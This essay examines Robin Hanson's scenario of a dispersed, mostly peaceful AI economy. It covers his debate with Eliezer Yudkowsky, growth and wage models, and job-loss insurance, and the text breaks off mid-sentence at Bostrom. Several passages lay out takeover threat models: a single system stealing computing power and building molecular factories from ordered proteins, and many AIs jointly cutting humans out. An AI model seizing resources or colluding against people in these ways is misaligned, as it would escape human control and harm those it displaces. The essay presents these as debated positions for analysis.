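# AI without a sudden takeoff: a mostly peaceful economy in which software does most jobs

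## The scenario and its terms

In *An Outside View of AI Control*, a 2017 post on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson described a future in which software does nearly all the work in the world economy, yet no single AI system seizes control of it. People have long argued over whether advanced AI would arrive as a sudden leap by one project or as a broad change across many firms and countries. Hanson expects the broad change, and he wrote the scenario to ask how people would keep control of AI if he is right.

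He calls it a "prototypical non-em non-foom mostly-peaceful outside-view AI scenario". Every part of that label except "prototypical" is an assumption the reader accepts for the sake of argument, and most of these assumptions need explaining.

### What Hanson stipulates

Hanson uses "AI scenario" to mean one where software does almost all jobs. People may still work because they enjoy it, but their work adds little value. This scenario goes much further than widespread automation, in which software takes over many tasks within jobs that people still hold. Its economy could still have recognizable firms, professions and nations.

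An "em", short for brain emulation, is software that runs a model of a particular human brain, made from a scan. If the model is good enough, the em thinks and behaves as the scanned person would, and its owners can copy it or run it faster. Hanson described an economy of ems in his book *The Age of Em*, and on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show he compared the upheaval they would cause with the Industrial Revolution or even the coming of farming. In the 2017 scenario, he supposes that ems are never feasible.

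The scenario leaves out emulations of human brains, or ems, although Hanson guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that they were a bit more likely than AI built on large language models (programs trained on great amounts of text) to reach human level first. Leaving them out probably makes his case harder to argue, because none of the capable machines would ever have been a person. A world of ems would keep much of what people value, since each em starts as a copy of someone, and he regards making ems as one way for humans to gain allies who can keep pace with a faster economy.

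"Foom" is a nickname for a sudden, local takeoff. Hanson gave his fullest definition in another post of 2017, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. In this scenario, a small team has an AI system, and both are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's basic design, and the improved system helps the team find several related innovations that improve it further. The rest of the world, including rival AI teams, improves much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than everyone else combined at a key task, either stealing resources or improving its own abilities. It uses that advantage to grow until it has in effect taken over the world. Hanson also allows for a version without the series of innovations, in which the system crosses a threshold beyond which extra size increases its ability disproportionately.

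He was explicit that foom requires something that starts small to overtake everything else. Machines far smarter than humans are not enough, even if they arrive soon, and neither is a world of smart machines that as a whole innovates much faster than ours.

In a non-foom scenario, by contrast, innovation is about as lumpy as it is now. Lumpiness is Hanson's word for how much of the total value of innovation comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Progress is lumpy in time when a field gains most of its ground in rare jumps, and lumpy across organizations when one team captures most of the gains. Either can happen without the other. If a laboratory publishes a great discovery, the whole field jumps and nobody stays ahead for long. A company that keeps ten thousand small improvements to itself can get far ahead of its rivals without any jump. Hanson's picture of foom combines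 the two kinds of lumpiness. He accepts that large advances happen and that innovation may be modestly lumpy within a particular industry. But in *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) wrote that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that a single project keeps secret for long.

*Lumpiness*, a wiki page of notes on Hanson's usage, says that he never makes clear how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy. It also raises the more serious problem that many small insights might have little visible effect until the last one completes a working whole. Ability would then jump although no single insight was large. A reader of Hanson's 2018 post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* gave the first atomic bomb as an example: each small improvement by itself left the yield at zero, but all of them together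 raised it to 22 kilotons of TNT. Hanson's scenario needs both a steady flow of small ideas and a steady rise in performance, and the first does not guarantee the second.

"Mostly peaceful" means that technologies of production matter much more than technologies of war and theft. Hanson still expects wars and revolutions, and thinks they could come more often per calendar year in an economy that changes faster.

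The last stipulation is to take the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the record of similar past cases. An inside view instead works from a model of the case itself. A builder estimating how long a job will take uses the inside view if he adds up the days needed for each step, and the outside view if he looks up how long his last twenty such jobs took. Hanson applies the outside view to AI by treating the control of future software as a problem like the control of machines and organizations in the past.

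Since at least 2008, when Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, people have disputed whether AI can be treated this way. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) records the exchange. Yudkowsky granted that the outside view does better when the cases have similar causes and human planners tend to be too optimistic. But he argued that it fails when the underlying causes change, and that people then disagree about which past cases are similar. In that situation, he said, one can only picture the causal process and draw loose, qualitative conclusions, a method he called the weak inside view. His example of such a change was minds that run a million times faster than human ones. Hanson answered that everything is new at some point and that people always make sense of new things with abstractions drawn from old ones. His own abstractions came from the study of economic growth,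 where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

Data probably can't settle whether AI is enough like earlier technology for the comparison to hold, because the two men disagree about which data are relevant. If AI is too different, Hanson's expectations about control lose much of their support, even in a world without ems or foom.

### How the scenario arose

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, mostly in November and December 2008. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts and the debate as a book.

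Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve one another in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to get better at building tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left the most important part unchanged, since the human brain still did most of the work and nobody could redesign it.

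In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed their points of agreement: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. He thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. By the end, he had decided that the main issue was locality, or whether one project could race far ahead of the others. He found that hard to imagine, though he could imagine the whole AI sector growing very quickly while developers shared standards and content.

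Nearly nine years later, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson argued that foom was still the main reason for society at large to worry about AI risk at that time. The only other motive he recognized was a desire to keep all future generations under the present one's tight control. He also asked his Twitter followers to choose between foom, a drift toward bad values and a collapse of property rights, and they most often chose foom.

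Hanson wrote the scenario after some readers complained to him privately that he had not addressed people whose worries did not depend on foom. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection in public. It cites Paul Christiano, who does not think foom highly likely but still considers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, urgent. Hanson left foom out of the scenario to see how much of the control problem remained, and concluded that failures of control would mostly harm the people who relied on the failed system and would rarely threaten the whole world.

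### Fast, dispersed and peaceful

An economy without foom could still grow very fast. Hanson guesses that the economy in his scenario might double every month, which would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. By comparison, Yudkowsky gave sixteen years as the doubling time of the present world economy.

In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson argues that growth would be faster because slow-growing humans would no longer hold the economy back. A historical pattern he described in 2008 also gives a similar figure. Growth has been steady for long stretches, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern holds, the next jump would take a few years at most and bring a doubling time of a week to a month. Four cases make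 a short series, and Hanson himself saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

How concentrated the change would be is a separate question. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson shares the expectation of rapid change once AI can replace almost all human workers. But he expects the change to spread across the world, while most people who work on AI risk expect it in one main system. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes a related distinction between discontinuous progress and progress that is merely very fast by human standards.

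Concentration also does not determine whether the future is peaceful. When Hanson wrote in 2008 as if a dominant competitor were by definition unfriendly, Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other might have no wish to kill people or order them about. A world of many AIs could be very bad for humans, as Yudkowsky argued near the end of his debate with Hanson. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun each other than that AIs as a group will not outrun humans, and that if the AIs did not care about people, they could agree to cut them out. Hanson answered that AIs would be wary of damaging the institutions that kept the peace among themselves.

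| Future | How fast? | How concentrated? | How peaceful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's scenario | Very fast; output might double monthly | Dispersed over many organizations | Mostly peaceful |
| Foom by a system that does not care about people | Very fast; hours to months | Concentrated in one system | Not peaceful |
| Many AIs jointly cut humans out | Very fast | Dispersed over many systems | Not peaceful |

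Evidence that many organizations share in innovation counts against foom. It does nothing to rule out the future in the bottom row.

### Hanson's dating

The scenario describes what the world would be like if software did most jobs and the other stipulations held. None of these conditions includes a date. In the same post, Hanson separately estimated that, without ems, this world was several centuries away. Two years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put AI at least a century away and perhaps several. The 2008 agreement on "within a century" does not contradict this, because it counted ems, which Hanson then expected in about two to six decades.

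Hanson started from what AI practitioners had told him about the pace of progress in their fields, which he extrapolated in 2012. The chance of an early surprise then depends on how lumpy progress is. Suppose the average expected wait is 200 years. If AI came from a single large advance that could happen at any time, the chance would be about half a percent every year, including the next, and Hanson told AI Impacts that this would be high enough to justify doing something now. If AI takes a vast number of small steps, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than the average, and arrival next year is close to impossible. He added that researchers with long experience did not think the goal was near, and that the current boom looked to him like earlier ones, which also had impressive demonstrations.

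Progress up to late 2026 has made this estimate much harder to defend. Redwood Research's 2026 paper *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems often complete very large software-engineering tasks when the results are easy to check. Its author expects faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, and notes that AI systems useful for AI research speed up that progress. Software engineering with easily checked results is still a long way from most jobs. But an extrapolation from past rates is wrong if the rate rises, and a gap of several centuries is hard to reconcile with machines that already do large pieces of skilled engineering. In 2019 Hanson said he would like to see someone track the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of AI progress, which seems a better test of a scenario about jobs than any demonstration.

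An earlier date would not change Hanson's scenario, but it would weaken the advice he drew from it. He suggested that people tempted to work on AI control in 2017 should consider saving their resources for later, or improving general institutions such as law and government, because so little was known so far in advance. That advice depends heavily on the scenario being centuries away. His claim that failures of control would stay mostly local depends instead on innovation being dispersed and on production mattering more than war and theft, whatever the year.

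## An economy in which software does most jobs

### Why firms and jobs could stay recognizable

Hanson starts his case for a familiar-looking economy with the way people build software. In a 1968 paper, *How Do Committees Invent*, Melvin Conway argued that organizations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. Programmers call this Conway's law. Two parts of a system have to fit together, so the people who build them have to talk, and people mostly talk through the channels they already have. If an organization confines talk to the chain of command, as an army does, its systems will resemble its organization chart. Asaria, in *Emergent Organization*, repeats a shorter version of the law, which says that if four groups work on a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run), the compiler will go through the code in four passes.

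In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson infers that the problem a piece of software solves usually only weakly constrains how the software is divided into parts, and that an organization's need to keep its familiar structures of communication and authority constrains it more. For example, if an insurance company replaces its staff with software one department at a time, the claims software will probably exchange the same files with the underwriting software as the two departments once did. If this happens everywhere, tasks could stay grouped into jobs, firms, professions, industries, cities and nations even though few people work in them.

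The argument is weaker once software writes most software. Conway's law describes makers who find communication slow and laborious, and AI systems may not. Asaria also points out that the structure of software can shape organizations. When programmers began to build large services out of many small, separate programs, companies reorganized themselves into teams small enough to feed with two pizzas. So the structure that software inherited from human organizations might gradually disappear. Still, Hanson claims only that the economy could keep a recognizable structure, and Conway's law is decent support for that.

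Firms would also have the same reasons to be large as they do now. Hanson attributes most of the concentration in today's economy to economies of scale and scope and to network effects. A car factory is bigger than a bakery because its presses only pay for themselves over many cars (scale). An airline sells cargo space on passenger flights because one flight serves both businesses (scope). People carry the payment card that most shops accept, and shops accept the card that most people carry (a network effect). These effects don't depend on one firm having made a great invention, and they would persist after software replaced the workers. A few giant firms in an AI economy would therefore not by themselves be evidence of foom.

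Some scale economies might get much stronger, though. Hanson noted this himself in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Since machine minds are cheap to copy, their owners would train a few intensely and then make many copies of the best, which a law firm can't do with its best human lawyer. In 2017, Hanson answered that training would be divided roughly as it is now, when workers learn general skills at school and specific ones on the job. Organizations far from the users would write the general tools, and organizations close to them would write the specific ones.

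### Narrow tasks and meta-tasks

Human brains come in one standard size, so an employer who hires a person for a simple task also gets someone who can do what Hanson calls meta-tasks, or tasks about other tasks. For example, a clerk who processes invoices also decides which invoice to do first, notices that the form is badly designed and shows a newcomer how to fill it in.

Software can be any size, so a firm can buy one program just large enough to read invoices and a very different one to decide how the firm should handle them. Hanson thinks this is why automation began with tasks that need much less than a whole brain. He expects an AI economy to separate meta-tasks, such as deciding how work should be done, from ordinary tasks much more than ours does, so most software would do something narrow.

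Hanson's argument about control depends on this step. Except for weapons, he sees little added danger in a program doing a narrow task extremely well, though it could do the task badly or a hostile party could take it over. People who work on AI risk worry most about a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal. Hanson thinks this danger arises mainly in tasks with a wide scope, such as investment, management, law and government. People would know where those tasks were and could watch them more closely.

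This rests on a view of intelligence that Hanson explained to AI Impacts in 2019. He thinks a mind is a large collection of tools, none fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. He said organisms and industries improve through lots of little things, though academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence.

Large language models complicate this view because developers train one general model that a firm can use to read invoices, plan work and write new programs. A firm that pays for computing still has a reason to use the smallest program that will do, and that reason gets stronger as the volume of work grows. But building and maintaining many specialized programs is expensive, and a general one may be cheaper overall. If firms choose general models, even narrow tasks may be done by general software. The software that reads invoices would then have abilities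 far beyond that job, and Hanson could no longer assume that only the software in charge of wide tasks needs watching.

### Why growth would speed up

Hanson estimated in his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The economy doesn't grow at that rate because equipment is of little use without workers, and workers take about twenty years to raise. A second lathe adds almost nothing for a machinist who already has one. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly argues that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in how many children people have, unless machines can substitute for human labor.

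If factories can make the workers too, this limit goes away. Economists describe the result with what they call an AK model:

Y = A × K

Y is output, K is capital (now including machine workers) and A is how much output a unit of capital yields. Returns don't diminish, because each new lathe comes with a machine worker to run it. If owners reinvest a share s of output, capital grows at rate s × A. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that capital yields its own value in output every month and owners reinvest 70 percent of it. Capital then grows at a continuous rate of 70 percent a month and doubles about once a month.

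Hanson had worked out a more cautious model in a 1998 paper. As Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, sets it up, output depends on labor L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K, with T standing for the general level of technology:

Y = T × L^a × K^b × M^c

The exponents measure how much each input matters. Labor is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them, L = H + U. At first U is zero because such machines cost too much. Write t for the growth rate of technology, n for population growth and p for the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth is then

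(t + a × n + c × p) / (1 − b − c) before machines replace labor, and

(t + (a + c) × p) / (1 − a − b − c) after.

Hanson set a at 0.25, b at 0.5 and c at 0.02. Technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, or a doubling every 16 years. The second gives 45 percent, or a doubling every 18 months. Its numerator is about five times as large, because the fast fall in computer prices now applies to labor as well, and its denominator is roughly half as large, because the economy can now produce labor.

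He called these parameters conservative. When he raised the exponents by a fifth, the doubling time fell below six months. When he let technology improve with experience, lowering the importance of human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 left the model with no steady growth rate. The model is too sensitive to these parameters to give reliable exact figures, but it does show that growth could rise tenfold without any machine being smarter than a person.

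### Where monthly doubling comes from

Hanson based his guess of one month more on history than on this formula. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted a series of curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred version has three eras of steady growth. He used the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as an earlier reference point.

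| Era | Doubling time | Speed relative to the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140 to 250 times |

The last row divides 6.3 years by each of the earlier speedups. But the world economy has never doubled that fast. The figure is the model's estimate of the doubling time that industrial growth is approaching as the slow change from farming finishes. With the measured doubling time of about 15 years, the farming-to-industry speedup is only about 60 times. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson gave the range of speedups as 60 to 250, but dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months, not his week to a month. His guess of a month is inside both ranges, but toward the fast end of the corrected one.

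An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. The present economy, which doubles every 15 years, grows about 4.7 percent a year and would need 180 years to grow as much. Hanson also thought the shift to faster growth could be abrupt. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the speeds involved, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change in trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

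Hanson tested his curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the twentieth century. A simpler version of his model, the sum of four exponential curves, came close with a prediction of 35-fold, but the version he prefers predicted 22-fold. The preferred version also fits more recent history poorly. It puts the halfway point of the change to industrial growth in 2020, which implies that world output would be doubling about every 13 years by then. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the actual doublings since the year 0, and the latest ones have been getting longer: 15 years for the one that ended in 1975, 20 years for the next, and more than 20 since.

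The earlier doublings on the same list took 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, which looks more like continuous acceleration than a few separate eras. Hanson's separate curves fit much better than a single accelerating one, with an average error under 2 percent compared with 10 percent, but they have more adjustable parameters. The data may be too poor to decide between them. A commenter under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had built a statistical model of the same history, doubted that fancy mathematics gives more insight here than verbal debate. He added that any curve fits unless the modeler is strict about errors.

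Hanson's estimates have changed a good deal. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), the mailing-list message that first announced the idea, gave a range from one month to four years. I read "monthly" more as "far faster than now" than as a measured quantity.

Present-day manufacturing offers a more direct check on how fast such an economy could grow. *The Industrial Explosion* reports that the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. It tentatively estimates that if robots built more robots, with plenty of AI to direct them but today's physical technology, their number would at first double in about a year. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* infers from wartime production surges doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for more mature types. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years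 in most Western countries, and an economy can't double every month while its factories take longer than that to build. These figures limit only the initial speed of growth, because later generations of machines might build much faster.

Hanson then argues that other kinds of change would speed up along with output. Most social rates of change are now close to the economy's doubling time, he says, so we should assume by default that they would keep their proportions, unless there is a specific reason to expect one to change relative to the rest. If the doubling time fell from 15 years to one month, a speedup of 180 times, a government's four-year term would correspond to about eight days.

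If the economy doubled every month, processes that involve human bodies or long distances would be slow relative to its growth. The economy would double 216 times in the eighteen years a child takes to grow up. Cargo that spent three weeks at sea would arrive in an economy about 60 percent larger than the one it left. Hanson accepts some of this, and in the IEEE Spectrum article he expected fast growth to discourage slow long-distance transport, favor local production and push slow human committees aside. Those changes would make the economy less recognizable than Conway's law alone suggests.

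### What happens to wages

Machines raise some wages and lower others. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, the people who designed cars and machined their parts earned more, because their work now contributed to far more sales. Saddle makers and stable hands earned less. The machines complemented the first group's work and replaced the second group's.

In Hanson's 1998 model, both effects are always present, but the balance between them changes. While intelligent machines are too expensive to build, human workers split a fixed share of output, so the wage is a × Y / H, where a is the share, Y is output and H is the number of workers. This wage rises with output per person. Once it pays to build machines that can do a worker's job, investors build them until a machine and a worker of equal ability earn the same. From then on, the wage falls with the price of computers.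 If that price halves every two years, the wage falls to a sixteenth of its earlier level in eight years. Hanson noted that it could fall below what a human needs to survive.

He then let machines take over one type of job after another, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. The change could still be quick. Machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years if computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows by 22 percent a year, and the human advantage is three times greater in the job at the 75th percentile than in the one at the 25th.

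In IEEE Spectrum, he compared the same process to a rising sea, with human tasks as land and machine tasks as water. If many tasks lay on a wide plateau just above the waterline, machines would take them over almost at once. He expected such a plateau mainly if the cheapest intelligent machines were brain emulations, whose strengths would be close to those of people. His 2017 scenario has no emulations. Software with an uneven mix of abilities would probably take over one group of tasks after another, and wages in different occupations would fall at different times.

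A more recent model reaches a less gloomy result. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and food are likely examples of the first, and hospitality and the arts of the second. As computing becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and output approaches

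Y = A × (Q + sum of CEU × H) + N

Q is the total amount of computing. H is the number of people with a given skill, and CEU is the computing it would take to replicate one of them at the most demanding work the skill allows. A is the output from one more unit of computing, and N is what people produce in supplementary work that nobody bothers to automate. The wage for any skill then has a ceiling:

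wage ≤ A × CEU

Suppose software needs four units of computing to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and a unit of computing is worth 50 cents elsewhere in the economy. The hour costs 2 dollars when software does it, so no employer will pay the bookkeeper more than that. If she can also do a job that would take software twenty units an hour, she can switch to it and earn up to 10 dollars an hour, though she might earn less if many others do the same. But computing has other uses, so her wage does not fall to zero.

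Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI, as long as computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, although individual workers could still lose. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than their new ones, the move would increase total output, so it would already have happened in an efficient economy.

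The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about abundance. In Restrepo's, an extra unit of computing adds the same amount of output however much computing there is already. In Hanson's, all inputs together have diminishing returns, as they would if land or materials were in short supply, and each extra machine is worth less than the last. Restrepo accepts that his argument about the separate zone fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other scarce resources. In their published reply, *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian give rare earth minerals as an example. They add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, and that workers who start from today's partial automation might not gain. People need land, food and energy to live, and machines would use at least the land and the energy, so I find Hanson's assumption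 safer for planning.

 

Labor's share of income shrinks in both models. Restrepo assumes a human brain is equivalent to roughly 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second and puts the world's computers at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore have 8,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all the computers, so labor's share would stay large until computing had doubled 13 to 23 times. After that, labor's share falls toward zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

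How soon that happens depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper and more plentiful. In Restrepo's basic model, output grows only as fast as computing does, or somewhat faster if AI also does the science. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing will keep improving at its historical pace. By figures they cite, the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Putting 8 percent into Hanson's formula gives growth of about 14 percent a year after machines replace labor, instead of 45, and output doubles in about five years. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, so machine labor gets cheaper faster than hardware does.

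How jobs are automated matters to workers as much as the end result. Restrepo finds that if computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to move between tasks. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they put each breakthrough to use immediately. Workers whose skills are still scarce earn a premium until software can do every task they can, and then their wage drops suddenly to the cost of the computing needed to do their work.

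### What people would live on

In another example with invented numbers, at today's prices, two households each have one worker who earned 20 dollars an hour for 2,000 hours a year. Software now does the same work for 2 dollars an hour. One household has 200,000 dollars in a fund that owns a share of the whole economy, and the other has no savings.

| Yearly income | Household with savings | Household without savings |
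|---|---|---|
| Wages before | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Wages after | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Wages after, plus a 5 percent return on savings | $14,000 | $4,000 |
| Wages after, plus a 45 percent return on savings | $94,000 | $4,000 |

The 45 percent return assumes that the fund grows as fast as the economy in Hanson's model. At that rate, the first household could replace its lost wages and still end the year with 250,000 dollars. The second household is in serious trouble at any rate of growth, and if wages fall as fast as computer prices, its 4,000 dollars will be 1,000 after four years.

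Hanson expects most people who own capital to be able to live on it. Owners of land, or of businesses that make and supply machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and even a small part of that wealth should pay for a comfortable life. The economist Bryan Caplan restated this view in *What the Future Holds*, writing that humans keep consuming well above subsistence while the machines, which vastly outnumber them, earn only enough to keep themselves running. The main objection, which Hanson raises himself in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, is that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages. People living on capital would also have to keep what they own, and whether they could is a separate dispute.

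Transfers would reach households without savings. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. An economy growing at anything like these rates could easily afford either, so the difficulty is political. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power, and people whose work nobody needs could no longer threaten to strike. Hanson has the more practical worry that a region that plans to tax its own citizens to support the rest can fail badly if the new wealth ends up elsewhere.

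His own proposal is insurance, bought well in advance. It works through a financial contract that doesn't need an insurance company:

1. Someone defines the event precisely. Hanson suggests that the share of people in the labor force falls from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years, before some set date.
2. A seller takes a broad asset, such as a share in a global index fund, and splits it into two claims. One becomes the full share if the event happens by the date, and the other becomes the full share if it doesn't.
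3. Workers buy the first claim, and investors who think the event unlikely buy the second.
4. If the event happens, workers sell their shares to pay for living expenses. If the date gets close and nothing has happened, they switch to claims with a later date.

Exactly one of the two claims will pay, so their prices must add up to the price of the share, and the seller takes no risk. If a share costs 100 dollars, the workers' claim might cost 4 and the investors' claim 96. An investor who is right about the future gets a 100-dollar share for 96 dollars. The prices would also provide a running estimate of how likely mass job loss is by a given date.

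Hanson estimates that insuring a 30,000-dollar job against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about 300 dollars a year. At fair odds, however, 300 dollars buys a payout of 30,000 dollars, which replaces only one year's wage, and the job is gone for good. To draw 30,000 dollars a year indefinitely at a 5 percent return, a worker would need 600,000 dollars, and the fair premium would be 6,000 dollars a year, a fifth of the wage. At a 45 percent return, the worker would need about 67,000 dollars, and the premium would be under 700. The insurance is cheap only if the assets do extremely well after the job is lost. Hanson expects that they will, but a cautious worker might also want to insure against the chance that they don't.

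The definition of the event also leaves gaps in coverage. The insurance would pay nothing if the decline took twelve years or stopped at 15 percent, or if only one profession disappeared. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society as a whole. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller the more people had insurance, which is true, but many people would have to buy it. Regulations may forbid selling such claims to ordinary workers, and Hanson admits that he has not yet persuaded any of the many people he knows who worry about AI to pursue the plan.

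## The case for a sudden, local takeoff

The idea that AI could set off a runaway improvement in AI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He welcomed the prospect, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them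 how to keep it under control.

Good's argument leaves out how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. If every machine took ten years to design a successor that was 1 percent better, progress would be too slow to count as an explosion. Good also didn't address how many groups would have such machines. The case for foom, a sudden takeoff by one small project, therefore adds three premises to his one, and each of the four could be true without the others.

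| Premise | What it would help explain |
|---|---|
| AI improves the work that produces AI | Why progress would speed up |
| One missing component holds back many finished ones | Why ability would jump |
| Owners can copy software at once | Why a research workforce could grow in hours |
| The leader can keep its gains private | Why one project would pull away from the rest |

### The return on intelligence

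The main question in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is how much ability a system gains each time it uses its present ability to improve itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and his team stopped the reaction after 28 minutes, or about fourteen doublings.

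The pile grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken about a second and a half. Fermi could run the experiment safely because he understood this beforehand. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands intelligence nearly as well. He adds that a system with goals, unlike uranium, has a reason to work around whatever slows it down, perhaps by stealing computing power.

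He offered the pile as an illustration and said that AI need not behave like uranium. He then described three possible worlds:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
- In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy contributes far more to AI progress than any one AI does, and growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
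- In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. The first system to reach this point rewrites its own software and buys or steals more hardware. It then works out how to design proteins, orders them by email from laboratories that deliver within three days, and uses them to build molecular factories and much faster processors.

Only the last of these is foom, and it is local because one system gets through the whole sequence before anyone else starts. High returns would not guarantee a local takeoff. Yudkowsky asked whether one AI "or a global population of AIs" could go critical, and he treated local versus distributed explosions as a separate question. If a thousand firms traded improvements, they could go critical together, and growth would be very fast with no single winner.

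### The origin of humans

Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes largely from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't take anything like ten times as long. Yudkowsky admits that this version is very simplified. He also warns against a cruder one that tries to measure how much intelligence a given amount of extra brain adds. When announcing the paper, he suggested that hominid brains grew because better wiring had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

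He also argues that farming, science and computers each helped people produce more, but people could not use any of them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms directly, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than human growth has been.

Human origins are also used to argue that a takeoff would be local. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet humans came to dominate every other large animal on Earth. A similarly modest change in one AI system might put it as far above other systems and people as humans are above other animals.

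Hanson replied that other species had no way to share in human innovations. A chimpanzee that watched people talk could not take up language and pass it on to its young. Human societies can copy one another, so although Britain industrialized first, Belgium, Germany and the United States soon had factories too, and Britain never outweighed the rest of the world combined.

The analogy depends on whether the leader's rivals would be more like chimpanzees or Belgium. AI companies today are much more like Belgium, because they hire each other's staff and can study each other's products. That could change if one system became so advanced that nobody else could understand or use its discoveries. But that system would already be far ahead by then, so the analogy is better at explaining how a leader might stay dominant than how it would become dominant.

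### From a fast takeoff to a single winner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest account of how speed could produce a single winner in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He started from a simple relation:

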